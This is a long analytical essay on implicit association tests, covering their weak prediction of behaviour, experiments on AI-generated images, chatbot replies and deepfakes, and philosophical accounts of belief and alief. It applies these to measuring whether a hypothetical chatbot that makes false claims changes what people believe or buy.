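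Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham replied differently in 2021. According to Schimmack, they said that a close relation between the IAT and self-reports fit how many researchers already thought about implicit attitudes. They also said that attitudes arise from people and situations together, and that plenty of evidence distinguished the two kinds of measure. Schimmack asks why anyone should use the more expensive one if both measure the same thing.

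Some of the evidence came from tests that measure how readily people associate themselves with death. Predicting suicide attempts would be very valuable, and people at risk have reasons to conceal that risk. Schimmack found eight studies that tested whether these scores predicted attempts over the next three to six months better than other information did. Five reported a statistically significant result, though he estimates that studies of this size should do so only 42 per cent of the time. He suspects that studies without significant results went unpublished. He may be right, but if each study had a 42 per cent chance of a significant result, five or more of the eight would still get one about one time in five. A better reason for doubt is that the eight studies recorded only 122 attempts in total.

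The disputes over publication bias, the suicide studies and the choice of model are about data, and larger studies with plans published in advance could resolve them. Schimmack complains that Kurdi and colleagues did not correct their average for publication bias, but they did look for it and found slightly larger correlations in unpublished studies than in published ones.

The purpose of a study determines whether brain activity should count as behaviour, whether 2 per cent is worth having, and whether a test has to beat self-reports to be useful. More data would not settle these questions. Two per cent might matter to a theorist who wants to know whether associations have any separate role, but it would rarely justify a longer experiment for someone studying whether a chatbot sells tablets. *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, an editorial introducing a collection of research,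 calls the gain over self-reports negligible.

That verdict may not hold for every subject. *An implicit measure of growth mindset uniquely predicts post-failure learning behavior* (2024) reports that a test of how readily people think of ability as something that can grow improved on self-reports in predicting what they do after failing. Reactions to failure are quick and often unplanned, so it is reasonable to expect an implicit test to help there. But Kurdi and colleagues found no sign that the IAT generally predicts spontaneous behaviour better than deliberate behaviour, although several theories say it should.

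### Small correlations and large populations

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied to Oswald and colleagues in 2015 that small effects can do a lot of harm when they reach many people, or the same person repeatedly. Oswald and colleagues answered that nobody knew how much these particular effects mattered to society.

Kurdi and colleagues consider the 5.7 million job openings in the United States in March 2017. They suppose that an equally qualified man and woman applied for each, and that managers' implicit gender bias correlated at 0.10 with their hiring decisions. They calculate that men would get 3.36 million of the jobs and women 2.34 million.

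The calculation is mistaken. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.44, which compares more biased managers' odds of choosing the man with those of less biased managers. Kurdi and colleagues treat it as the odds of hiring the man instead of the woman. Suppose half the managers have high bias scores and choose the man 55 per cent of the time, while the other half choose him 45 per cent of the time. The correlation is 0.10, but men and women get equal numbers of jobs. If the figures were 45 and 35 per cent, the correlation would be almost the same and women would get more jobs than men.

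Replication Index's *Anti-Black Bias on the IAT predicts Pro-Black Bias in Behavior* (2019) reanalysed data from experiments in which people's decisions had favoured Black candidates on average. IAT scores in such data might help identify which people favoured Black candidates more, but they can't show which group the decisions favoured overall.

The general argument holds despite the mistake. In the first version of the hiring example, high scorers fill 2.85 million of the jobs. If they started to behave like low scorers, the share of those jobs going to men would fall by 10 percentage points, moving 285,000 jobs from men to women. But this assumes that whatever the test measures causes the hiring decisions. If high scorers favour men for some other reason, such as working in firms with old-fashioned bosses, changing their associations would not move any jobs.

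A single score is still not useful for judging one person, and Kurdi and colleagues advise against using an IAT to decide whom to hire.

### Whether changing the score changes the behaviour

Researchers studying AI mostly want to know how people behave after a chatbot changes their beliefs or associations. Even an implicit score that predicts behaviour well may not predict this, because an earlier experience, such as a bad reaction to a sleeping pill, may have caused both a person's negative association with the pill and their refusal to buy it.

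*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on whether implicit scores predict behaviour. It combined 492 experiments, with 87,418 participants, that tried to change scores on the IAT or similar tasks. The methods included showing people admired members of a disliked group, telling them to try not to be biased, and tiring them out mentally. Because the experiments assigned people at random, they could show whether a method changed behaviour, as well as whether scores and behaviour were correlated.

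Many methods changed implicit scores a little. Directly weakening an association, for example with pictures that contradicted it, lowered scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average. The effect on behaviour was 0.10, which Forscher and colleagues call trivial. Six procedures that made people feel threatened changed behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations but implicit scores by an undetectable 0.05.

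Forscher and colleagues then estimated how much of the change in behaviour came through the change in scores. They multiplied a procedure's effect on the score by the relation between score and behaviour among people who had the same procedure. In the 63 samples with enough data, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero for every type of procedure. One possible explanation is that associations are what they call a "scar", left behind by ideas that people often meet together, and have little effect on behaviour.

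The data don't rule out that associations cause behaviour, because the effect would have been hard to detect. In these experiments, implicit scores and behaviour correlated at only 0.09. If that correlation were entirely causal, lowering scores by 0.23 standard deviations would change behaviour by 0.23 × 0.09, or 0.02 standard deviations. Allowing for an implicit test with a reliability of 0.5 doubles this to 0.04. An experiment would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small.

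Whether the true effect is zero or 0.04, a typical change in implicit scores still gives little reason to expect a noticeable change in behaviour, so the scores are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour directly. FitzGerald, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes*, reviewed 30 articles on reducing bias and found some methods promising, such as showing people examples that contradict a stereotype. But they judged success by scores on the IAT and similar tests, so the review can't show whether those methods reduced discrimination.

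Forscher and colleagues mention other explanations for the missing link between implicit scores and behaviour. Some procedures told people to fake their scores, which would change the scores without changing any association. The measures of behaviour also varied. Some recorded real actions, such as how close people sat to someone, while others recorded intentions to drink or willingness to join a hypothetical drinking game. Only 3 per cent of the samples received more than one session, so the data provide little evidence about what months of contact with a chatbot might do.

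The most important limit for research on AI is that Forscher and colleagues included only associations that people already had, while chatbots often discuss products and policies that their users have never heard of. Forscher and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Smith, Ratliff and Nosek presented unfamiliar policies and randomly attributed each one to Democrats or Republicans. Changes in implicit attitudes accounted for the changes in what people said about the policies, both immediately and five days later. New associations may therefore have more influence than small changes to old ones. But the outcome was another attitude, not a behaviour such as voting or spending money.

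Recent work has not filled this gap. *Measuring associations among British national identification, group norms and social distancing behaviour* (2025) used an IAT to measure how readily people associated social distancing with being British, but it relied on self-reports of distancing. Adding an implicit test to an experiment with real payments, like the supplement study by Akbulut and colleagues, could show whether the chatbot changed both associations and purchases. It would not show that one change caused the other, because the chatbot might also have persuaded people that the supplement was good value.

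## What implicit tests have found after exposure to AI-made content

Few experiments have given people an implicit test after showing them AI-made material, and those used pictures, recordings and short posts instead of persuasive conversations. Scores changed a great deal for a man nobody had heard of but hardly at all for familiar stereotypes about men and women.

### Generated pictures of physicists and nurses

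In three experiments, Sim and colleagues told a total of 1,881 Americans that they were trying out a new image generator. Participants picked prompts from a list, such as "physicist", "nurse" or "DVD", and said how many of the four resulting pictures looked like real photographs. Stable Diffusion XL generated all the pictures, but the researchers controlled how many showed men and how many showed women. Participants then took the IAT on gender and brilliance.

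In the first experiment, one group saw images showing only men as physicists and engineers and only women as nurses and librarians. The image generator's output is similarly skewed by default. When the researchers asked it for 100 software developers, an image classifier labelled only 2 as women, though women hold about 20 per cent of those jobs in the United States. Yet the group that saw the stereotyped images had an average D score of 0.18, slightly below the 0.20 of a control group that saw only objects. The upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval was a rise in bias of 0.16 standard deviations.

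Sim and colleagues suggest that people already held the stereotype, so a few dozen more pictures that fitted it could add little. They leave open whether repeated exposure would have more effect. People who used image generators more often agreed more with the stereotype, but they may have differed before they started using them.

Another group saw pictures that reversed the stereotypes, in which all the physicists were women and all the nurses were men. The table gives the average D scores in each experiment.

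| Experiment | Saw only objects | Saw reversed stereotypes | Reduction in standard deviations (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.07 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 | −0.09 to 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.29 to 0.14 |

Sim and colleagues report in their abstract that the reversed pictures lowered bias in the first two experiments, but the result of the second depends on the comparison group. The difference from people who saw only objects could easily be chance (p = 0.25), and the difference from an extra group that took the IAT without using the generator only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.049).

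The three estimates are more informative together. The standard method weights each one by 1 ÷ (standard error)², so that precise results count for more. Here every standard error is about 0.11, so the pooled estimate is close to a simple average:

(0.29 + 0.13 − 0.08) ÷ 3 = 0.11

The average result of the three experiments has a standard error of 0.11 ÷ √3, or about 0.06, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.23. The data are consistent with a small reduction in bias, of about 0.04 points on the D scale, and also with no reduction. This interval assumes that the pictures had the same true effect in each experiment. If they did, chance would produce results this far apart only about one time in eighteen. Allowing the true effect to vary between experiments widens the interval to roughly −0.10 to 0.32.

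Even 0.11 may be too high. The researchers ran the second and third experiments partly to confirm a result that had stood out among four comparisons in the first, and such results are often partly due to chance. Those two experiments alone average 0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. An experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.11, and these had about 170.

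Sim and colleagues wonder whether the third experiment failed because they ran it in February 2025, shortly after the American presidential inauguration, when people may have been worn out by news about diversity and AI. That is possible, but if the true effect is tiny, the result doesn't need a special explanation.

### Searching for pictures of occupations

Stereotyped pictures seemed to have a larger effect when people searched for them themselves. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 Americans use Google. Its algorithms chose what they saw, but AI had not made the pictures. One group searched for pictures of 22 occupations, and another searched Google News for written descriptions of them. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated which gender they most associated with each occupation,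 from −1 (female) to 1 (male). They then took an IAT that paired men with science and women with the liberal arts, and repeated it three days later.

People who had looked for pictures gave more strongly gendered ratings than either of the other groups, by 0.06 on average. The difference was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.62 among people who had looked for pictures and −0.32 among people who had read descriptions.

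The IAT results were less clear. The picture group's average D score was 0.11 higher than the control group's (p = 0.005), but only 0.05 higher than the text group's, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The comparison with the text group is the better test of whether pictures matter, because both groups had spent the session looking up occupations.

Three days later, only the picture group still scored detectably higher than the control group. Guilbeault says in a Stanford University article that the effect is not "a flash in the pan". A stereotype that had only come to mind during the task should have faded by then, so the retest is useful evidence of a longer-lasting effect. But it doesn't show that the effect of pictures outlasted the effect of text, because the picture and text groups' scores may have differed very little. Guilbeault and colleagues call their IAT findings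 "suggestive", partly because IAT scores were less stable than ratings across their two studies.

Sim and colleagues may have found no such rise for several reasons. People who choose a picture and then rate the gender of an occupation probably think harder about gender than people who are checking whether pictures look real. The IAT on science and the arts also matched the pictures more closely, since the occupations came from science, technology and the arts. A picture of a male physicist links men to science directly, but it links men to brilliance only if the viewer thinks of physicists as brilliant. The difference between the two studies may also be due to chance.

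### ChatGPT's replies to sexist posts

Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025), in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, tested whether AI-written replies could weaken a stereotype. They showed 1,247 Americans ten short exchanges in the style of social media. A control group read only about subjects such as hiking and pets. For the other three groups, five of the exchanges began with a stereotype, such as that women are bad at science. One of these groups saw neutral replies to the stereotypes. In the second group, ChatGPT's replies pointed out that people of any gender can have the trait, and in the third, they offered contrary facts, though the researchers did not check whether these were true.

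Afterwards everyone took an IAT that paired men with careers and women with family. Neither kind of ChatGPT reply detectably changed the average score or how much people said they agreed with stereotypes. Yet readers rated the two kinds of reply 63 and 64 out of 100 for how well they challenged stereotypes, so a company relying on those ratings would have thought the replies were working.

An implicit test could have detected a change here that self-report might miss, because agreement with the stereotypes averaged only 17 out of 100 and had little room to fall. IAT scores had more room, averaging 0.42 among men and 0.55 among women in the control group, but they also stayed about the same.

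Kiritchenko and colleagues found more effects when they divided people by age and gender. Contrary facts were associated with lower IAT scores among people over 35 (p = 0.01) and higher scores among younger women (p = 0.09). They conclude that such replies should be tailored to the reader's identity. But dividing people by gender, by age and by both creates eight overlapping groups, and comparing three kinds of exchange with the control in each group makes 24 tests. They sometimes counted p-values just under 0.10 as significant, and by that standard two or three of the tests should be significant by chance. They report five significant results, some of which involve the same people.

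The finding for people over 35 is worth testing again. In the second experiment by Sim and colleagues, the reversed pictures also seemed to work better on older people, but there was no sign of this in their first experiment. In the first, frequent users of image generators seemed to respond most, but this pattern did not reappear in the second.

### First impressions of a stranger

*Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions* (Hughes, Fried and colleagues, 2021) reports much larger effects. Across seven experiments, 2,558 people watched or listened to a stranger called Chris, who said either very good or very bad things about himself. Some recordings were genuine and others were deepfakes. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between people who heard the good things and people who heard the bad things.

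| Recording | Self-reported attitude | IAT | Intentions towards Chris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine video | 2.60 | 1.37 | 1.74 |
| Deepfake video with invented statements | 2.35 | 1.36 | 1.70 |
| Deepfake of his voice | 3.21 | 1.41 | 3.06 |
| Deepfakes, among people who recognised them as fake | 2.18 | 1.37 | 1.59 |

An IAT difference of 1.36 means the average person who saw the good video had a more favourable score than about 91 per cent of those who saw the bad one.

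In the last row, people who knew that the video was fake still gave answers about Chris that shifted, and they shifted more than their IAT scores did. An implicit test might have been expected to help here, because someone who knows that a video is fake has a good reason to say they have no opinion of Chris, even if his name still brings bad deeds to mind. Their IAT score would then have shown an influence that their answers concealed.

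Some of the people who identified a recording as a deepfake may not have suspected anything while watching it. Hughes and colleagues asked whether the recording was fake after explaining what deepfakes are, and people answered correctly only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So some of those who "recognised" a deepfake had probably guessed. Guessing can't fully explain why deepfakes influenced people who recognised them, since Spearing and colleagues found that a deepfake affected people's judgements even when it came with a warning.

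The IAT differences are smaller than the self-reported ones partly because IAT scores contain more random error, which increases the standard deviation. Correcting for this error, assuming the IAT's usual internal consistency of 0.80, raises the IAT difference of 1.36 only to 1.52 (1.36 ÷ √0.80). The IAT also gave nearly the same result for the deepfake video and the deepfake voice, while self-reported attitudes differed considerably. In these experiments, asking people how they felt about Chris was easier and more sensitive than using the IAT.

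The effects for Chris are about twelve times the pooled effect of the reversed pictures. Part of this difference comes from the design, because Hughes and colleagues compared a video that made Chris look good with one that made him look bad, rather than with a neutral one. If the two videos moved people equally far from neutral, each accounts for half of the 1.36, or 0.68, which is still about six times the pooled effect.

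The main reason is probably that people knew nothing else about Chris. As a rough model, suppose that someone's impression of a person is the average of everything they have heard about them, with each item scored from −10 to 10. If the first thing they hear about Chris scores −8, their impression of him is −8. If they have already heard 99 things about a politician, averaging 2, another that scores −8 lowers their impression only from 2 to 1.9. By adulthood, people have seen far more than 99 examples of men and women in connection with intelligence.

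People also start with similar views of a stranger like Chris but differing views of politicians and stereotypes, so the same change in views gives a larger d for Chris.

Deepfakes of well-known people seem to have weaker effects, as this account predicts. Hedrih reports that the fake scandals about two Irish politicians modestly influenced attitudes overall, but one of the two stories had no effect. Those experiments relied on questions, so they can't show whether IAT scores would have changed. Ching and colleagues list the outcomes of the 22 peer-reviewed deepfake studies they reviewed, and none is an implicit test. None of the studies followed people up later.

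People start with no opinion of a new sleeping tablet, as they did with Chris, whereas they have known stereotypes about women for years. A chatbot that introduced people to the tablet could therefore change their IAT scores a good deal in one conversation, but asking them whether they liked it would probably show a change too.

### Finger tapping and slow answers

Some researchers have looked for hidden influence with timed tasks that are not standard implicit tests. *Five minutes of exposure to fake news* (Ellwood, 2021) describes an experiment by Zach Bastick with 233 students in France. The students tapped a key as fast as they could, read a short article and tapped again. One invented article linked fast tapping to success and happiness, another linked it to deviance and brutality, and a control text did not mention it. The students who read the positive article tapped about 5 per cent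 faster, after allowing for practice. Their guesses about how much their speed had changed were unrelated to the actual change, and Bastick concluded that fake news can alter behaviour without people noticing.

The experiment does not establish that the students were unaware of the article's effect on them. Someone who normally taps 60 times in ten seconds would need only three extra taps to be 5 per cent faster, which is hard to notice. The students may still have known that they were trying harder because successful people tap fast. Asking them whether the article had affected their effort would have been a better test of awareness. The unflattering article should also have slowed its readers down, but they tapped about 1.5 per cent faster, which was not detectably different from the control group.

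Bastick went further and argued that an effect of 5.15 per cent on every American voter would have been enough to overturn the popular vote in 2012 and 2016, when the margins were 3.86 and 2.09 per cent. But a 5 per cent rise in average tapping speed doesn't mean that 5 per cent of people changed what they did, let alone that 5 per cent would change their vote. Ching and colleagues cite Bastick's paper among sweeping claims about misinformation and democracy, and again when they complain of "rampant speculation" about effects on behaviour. Bastick more modestly calls the result "initial evidence" in the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Would you notice if fake news changed your behavior?*

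In a newer experiment, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked 122 Spanish speakers how far they agreed with statements about men and women, and timed their answers (*Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*). Half the statements, such as "men suppress their feelings", came from Google's autocomplete, and people had written the rest to describe real patterns. Telling participants that AI had produced some of the statements had almost no effect overall on how far they agreed or how quickly they answered.

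The label did slow people down on human-written statements, from a typical 2.9 seconds to 3.2, perhaps because they were checking for signs of AI. But the wording of the statements also differed between the two questionnaires, and people can answer slowly because they doubt a statement, read it carefully or have a longer sentence to read. An IAT avoids the difference in wording because it uses the same words in both pairings.

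### Where an implicit test added information

An implicit test adds information about an AI's influence if its scores change when answers to a comparable direct question do not. Only the first experiment with the image generator comes close to showing this. The reversed pictures lowered IAT scores but did not detectably change agreement with the stereotype or answers about which gender people associated with genius. However, with groups that small, the direct questions could have missed a change of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, so the experiment doesn't establish that the two measures responded differently. The third experiment, if anything, suggests the opposite pattern. Among women, the pictures they had seen were related to whether they wanted generators to show equal numbers of men and women, but IAT scores did not detectably change.

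The IAT did show a difference between women's and men's associations that questions alone would have missed, but AI had not caused it. In the control group, which read about hiking and pets, women had higher IAT scores than men but agreed less with the stereotypes (14 versus 22 out of 100). Within each gender, the two measures were essentially uncorrelated. Women's IAT scores may be higher because they more often have to think about how work fits with family, whatever they believe about who should do which.

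Researchers don't need timed tests to detect influence that people may not notice. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), 570 people assessed job applicants whose profiles carried real faces, retouched faces or attractive AI-made ones. Applicants with AI-made faces were not detectably more likely to advance to interview than those with real faces (84.8 per cent compared with 82.5 per cent). But seeing the AI-made faces lowered people's ratings of candidates with real faces. Random assignment let the researchers measure this effect from ordinary ratings, without asking people whether the faces had influenced them. A study of the sleeping-tablet chatbot could similarly ask people to rate a rival tablet that the chatbot never mentioned.

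## What to conclude when the measures disagree

People who talked to the sleeping-tablet chatbot might rate the tablet as safer than the control group does, but not buy more of it. Before concluding that the chatbot changed what people say but not what they do, researchers should test whether the two effects differ. One effect can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the true effects are equally large.

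In the supplement study by Akbulut and colleagues, for example, the odds ratio was 1.42 for preferences and 1.16 for the paid trial. The ratio of the first to the second is about 1.2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.8. This calculation treats the two results as independent, although the same people contributed to both. The interval includes 1, so the two effects may be equally large, and the difference between them does not yet need an explanation.

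### Ordinary explanations for a split

Random error can hide a change on one measure but not on another. Suppose the chatbot shifts people's beliefs and their associations by the same amount, 0.30 standard deviations. If the safety rating has a reliability of 0.9 and the IAT has a reliability of 0.5, researchers should see shifts of about 0.28 on the rating and 0.21 on the IAT. With 200 people in each group, they would have an 81 per cent chance of detecting the first shift and a 56 per cent chance of detecting the second, so they would quite often detect only one.

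Measures can also disagree because a rating scale has a maximum. Someone who already rates the tablet's safety at 95 out of 100 can raise that rating by only five points, but may still buy it for the first time. Researchers can address this by repeating the comparison among people who could have changed on both measures.

A yes-or-no act creates a different problem, because a person's attitude can improve a good deal without becoming strong enough to make them act. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, develop an idea that the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed more than fifty years earlier. People show how strong an attitude is by how much cost they will bear for it, and saying is usually cheaper than doing. Kaiser and Wilson use the Rasch model, in which

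probability of acting = e^(a − c) ÷ (1 + e^(a − c))

Here a is the strength of the person's attitude and c is the difficulty of the act. The table shows what happens if a chatbot raises a from 0 to 1.

| Act | Cost (c) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing that the tablet is worth trying | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| Buying a month's supply | 4 | 1.8% | 4.7% |

The same change in attitude adds 23 percentage points to agreement and 3 to purchases. With 200 people in each group, researchers would almost certainly detect the first change and would miss the second more often than not. But the odds rise by the same factor, 2.7, in both rows. Researchers can therefore quickly check for this artefact by comparing odds ratios instead of percentage points, at least among people who start with similar attitudes. The model assumes that an act is about equally hard for everyone, which may not be true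 of a £15 purchase.

Cost can explain why people say they favour something but don't act on it. It can't easily explain why they would act on an opinion they don't report, because anyone willing to pay £15 for a tablet should also be willing to tick a box in its favour. So when people's actions change but what they say doesn't, the difference is more likely to need another explanation, unless the opinion is embarrassing to admit.

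The two measures may also be about different things. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, describe every attitude and behaviour by its target, action, context and time. They reviewed the research and found strong relations between attitudes and behaviour only where at least the target and the action matched. Most chatbot studies don't follow this principle, which is called the principle of compatibility.

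| Element | Safety rating | Order page |
|---|---|---|
| Target | This tablet | This tablet |
| Action | None | Buying a month's supply |
| Context | An anonymous survey | A shop, at £15 |
| Time | Unspecified | This evening |

The standard illustration is a 1979 study of contraception by Davidson and Jaccard, which Macmillan's *Predicting Behavior* summarises. Women's use of the Pill was unrelated to their attitudes to birth control in general but correlated with their attitudes to taking the Pill. Similarly, a person's general support for a cause is a poor match for whether they sign a particular petition on a given day.

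Researchers can fix the mismatch by asking about the specific purchase, such as how good an idea it would be to buy the tablet this evening for £15. If that rating rises but purchases don't, the disagreement is harder to dismiss. Researchers can also add up many acts, such as buying the tablet, recommending it and finishing the packet, because a general attitude predicts the total better than it predicts any single act. The question about buying can't replace the one about safety, because someone can think the purchase is a good idea without having come to believe anything false.

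Finally, the tasks differ in form. A rating item is a sentence about one tablet, while an IAT compares two tablets using single words. Differences like these can make even two timed tests disagree. Schimmack lists correlations from Vianello and Bar-Anan's data in which the IAT agreed less with evaluative priming, another timed test, than with self-reports.

| Subject | IAT and self-ratings | IAT and priming | Priming and self-ratings |
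|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Politics | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Self-esteem | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

If the timed tests measured a hidden attitude that self-ratings missed, they should agree with each other more than with self-ratings. Comparing the first two columns is a little unfair, because priming is too noisy to agree well with any measure. Comparing the last two avoids this problem, and for race, priming did agree somewhat better with the IAT than with self-ratings. That could reflect an attitude people don't report, or a skill that helps with both tasks. A gap between a rating and one IAT is therefore weak evidence of a gap between conscious and unconscious attitudes. The evidence would be stronger if the rating compared the same two tablets in the same words as the IAT, and if the study added a second kind of indirect test.

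### When a real difference remains

If people's stated beliefs have changed but their actions haven't, they may have answered out of politeness. Paying for correct answers or disguising the follow-up would help to test this. They may also believe the tablet is safe but not think it is worth £15. To test that, researchers could offer it free to a random half of each group. If, among people offered it free, the chatbot group takes more of it than the control group, the new belief was probably real but too weak to make people pay £15.

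People may also fail to apply what they believe. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) imagines a man who reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed, understands at once that he needs another route, and still drives towards the bridge on each of the next two mornings. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025) discuss "belief-to-behavior inferences" in *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*. Someone who learns that a tablet is safe still has to infer that she should take it. A reminder on the order page would test whether people believe the claim but aren't thinking of it. If so, the reminder should increase purchases.

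The petition experiments found nearly the opposite pattern, with a large rise in signatures and a small one in support. A chatbot can get people to act on what they already think, or wear them down. It can also convince them of something the survey didn't ask about, such as that the tablet it is promoting will sell out tonight. Asking people about each of the chatbot's claims would help, but removing the false claim from a random half of the conversations is a better test. If fewer people buy the tablet without the claim, the claim caused some of the purchases, even if buyers say they ignored it. If purchases stay the same, the claim probably didn't cause them, although some people may have believed it.

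A change that appears only in the implicit score deserves the most suspicion, because a noisy test with many possible scoring methods will sometimes produce an effect by chance. If a second sample shows the same change, researchers still need to know whether people responded to the chatbot's claim or only to the words it used. They could test this with two scripts that mention the tablet and poison equally often, one claiming that the tablet contains poison and the other that it doesn't. If both scripts make people quicker to pair the tablet with danger, the likely cause is repetition of the words. If the scripts push scores in opposite directions, people responded to the claim. Neither result would show that anyone is hiding a belief.

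Sometimes every measure shifts even though people reject the source. For example, viewers who knew that a video of a politician confessing was a deepfake still leaned towards thinking the politician guilty. Some of them may think that the video is fake but its claim is true, so researchers should ask about the video and the claim separately, then let people bet on the claim. People who bet that the claim is true believe it, whatever they think of the video. It is harder to classify people who bet against the claim but still treat the politician as guilty.

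### Whether someone can believe what she denies

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a woman that her pharmacy's own-brand sleeping tablets contain lead. She immediately decides that it made this up, tells her sister the tablets are fine, and would bet £100 that they are. Yet she leaves the packet in the drawer every night and pays twice as much for the brand the chatbot recommends. The chatbot has influenced her, but whether it has deceived her depends on whether she believes the false claim, and philosophers disagree about what belief is.

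One answer is that people believe what they sincerely judge to be true. Schwitzgebel attributes this view to Aaron Zimmerman and discusses it using an imaginary professor, Juliet. She has studied the evidence and argues with conviction that all races are equally intelligent, but she is surprised when a Black student says something clever, and her bias affects her grading. Zimmerman would say that Juliet does believe the races are equally intelligent, partly because it would be strange to call her ignorant of this or to try to argue her into it. By the same reasoning, the woman believes that her tablets are clean and that the chatbot hasn't deceived her.

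One objection is that Juliet's Black students seem to be right when they say she doesn't really think they are as clever as white students. *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* draws on work by the philosopher Peter Carruthers to make a more radical objection. What people experience as conscious beliefs may be only inner speech, from which they quickly, and sometimes wrongly, guess what they believe. The woman's sincere denial would then be evidence about what she believes, but it could be wrong.

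Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, agrees that the woman believes the truth, but explains her behaviour by adding a second mental state, an "alief". An alief is a thought, a feeling and a readiness to act that a cue triggers together. People who step onto a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon believe that it will hold them, or they would stay off it. Their alief is something like "Really high up, long long way down. Not a safe place to be!"

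Gendler's best evidence for this comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin. People watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then put a label reading "sugar" on one and "sodium cyanide" on the other. They chose which bottle got which label and knew both held sugar, but were still reluctant to eat from the one marked as cyanide. In a later version the label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and people still hesitated. Gendler concludes that alief doesn't involve accepting anything as true, even in imagination. The result also suggests that people could still feel some of the unease after reading a fact-check that found no lead in the tablets.

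If an alief doesn't involve accepting a claim, giving someone an alief isn't enough to deceive them. The chatbot has manipulated the woman, and perhaps harmed her, without making her believe anything false. In *Resisting Aliefs*, Kwong (2012) objects that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. The woman may simply want to avoid the nasty feeling she gets when she looks at the packet, and think that avoiding it is worth the extra money. This objection is strong here because ordering from a different shop every month takes planning, and alief explains that less naturally than it explains a moment's hesitation over a bottle.

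Schwitzgebel argues that there need not be a yes-or-no answer to whether someone believes something. On his account, believing something means having a range of tendencies, including what one says, does, feels and infers. Juliet has some of the tendencies that make up a belief in equality and lacks others, so she is somewhere between believing and not believing. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after printing. Its owner can call it stable when lending it to someone who wants to play games, and unstable when the borrower has a dissertation to print.

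On this view the chatbot may have partly deceived the woman, depending on how much of her behaviour it has affected. Schwitzgebel thinks a person trembling on a glass floor still believes it is solid, because the trembling is a small exception to everything else they would do. If the woman avoids the packet but would happily give the tablets to her children, she believes the tablets are clean. If she would also keep them from her children and suspect the tablets whenever she had a headache, her belief is more divided. A researcher can measure how widely her behaviour has changed by recording several acts instead of one.

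Schwitzgebel accepts that, on this view, the woman may know that her tablets are clean without quite believing it. That sounds odd, and most philosophers have held that knowing something implies believing it. The view also makes it hard to count how many people a chatbot deceived. But Schwitzgebel allows simple answers when a conversation calls for them. If an impostor introduces himself as Jerry and the question is whether his listener saw through the trick, it is fine to say that the listener believed him, even if the listener forgets the name a minute later.

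Mandelbaum (2014) would say the woman has a false unconscious belief. In *Attitude, Inference, Association*, he argues that implicit biases come from unconscious beliefs with the structure of sentences, such as "these tablets contain lead", rather than from mere links between ideas. If they came from mere links, good arguments should affect them no more than bad ones that use similar words. But in a 2009 study by Pablo Briñol and colleagues, strong arguments for hiring more Black professors, such as smaller classes at no extra cost, improved people's race IAT scores. Weak arguments, such as that the university would look trendy, did not, although they mentioned Black professors just as often.

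Another experiment, by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, is harder to explain with associations. People learned bad things about one stranger and then learned that he disliked another. A priming test showed that they came to like the second stranger. Two negative associations should produce a worse impression, whereas reasoning that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" leads to a better one.

If Mandelbaum is right about cases like the woman's, the chatbot may have deceived her even though she consciously rejects what it told her. But the experiments show only that the states behind implicit scores respond to meaning. *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* accepts much of his evidence but denies that these states are beliefs, because they don't affect behaviour in the systematic way beliefs do. The weak correlations between IAT scores and behaviour support that reply. Byrd (2019),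 in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, argues that if something other than retraining associations can change implicit bias, both the associative view and its newer rival would be false. Mandelbaum concedes that indirect tests don't correlate highly with one another, and that treating them as measures of one thing is an idealisation.

Another problem is that an account of unconscious belief can count too much as belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicit Bias* describes a wider view of Mandelbaum's on which people will believe both that dogs are made out of paper and that they aren't. If considering an idea is enough to believe it, a chatbot deceives everyone who reads a false sentence, including fact-checkers. We then can't use the account to distinguish people who fell for a lie from people who saw through it.

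Machery, in *What is an Attitude?*, thinks the search for a hidden attitude is a mistake. He treats an attitude as a trait like honesty, meaning a broad tendency to think and behave in certain ways. Associations, beliefs, emotions and self-control all contribute to it, but none of them is the attitude. Someone who sincerely thinks he is brave and then runs away is wrong about himself, and doesn't have "implicit cowardice". Machery adds that his view predicts that indirect tests will forecast behaviour poorly, as they do, because each measures only one or a few of the things that contribute to the trait.

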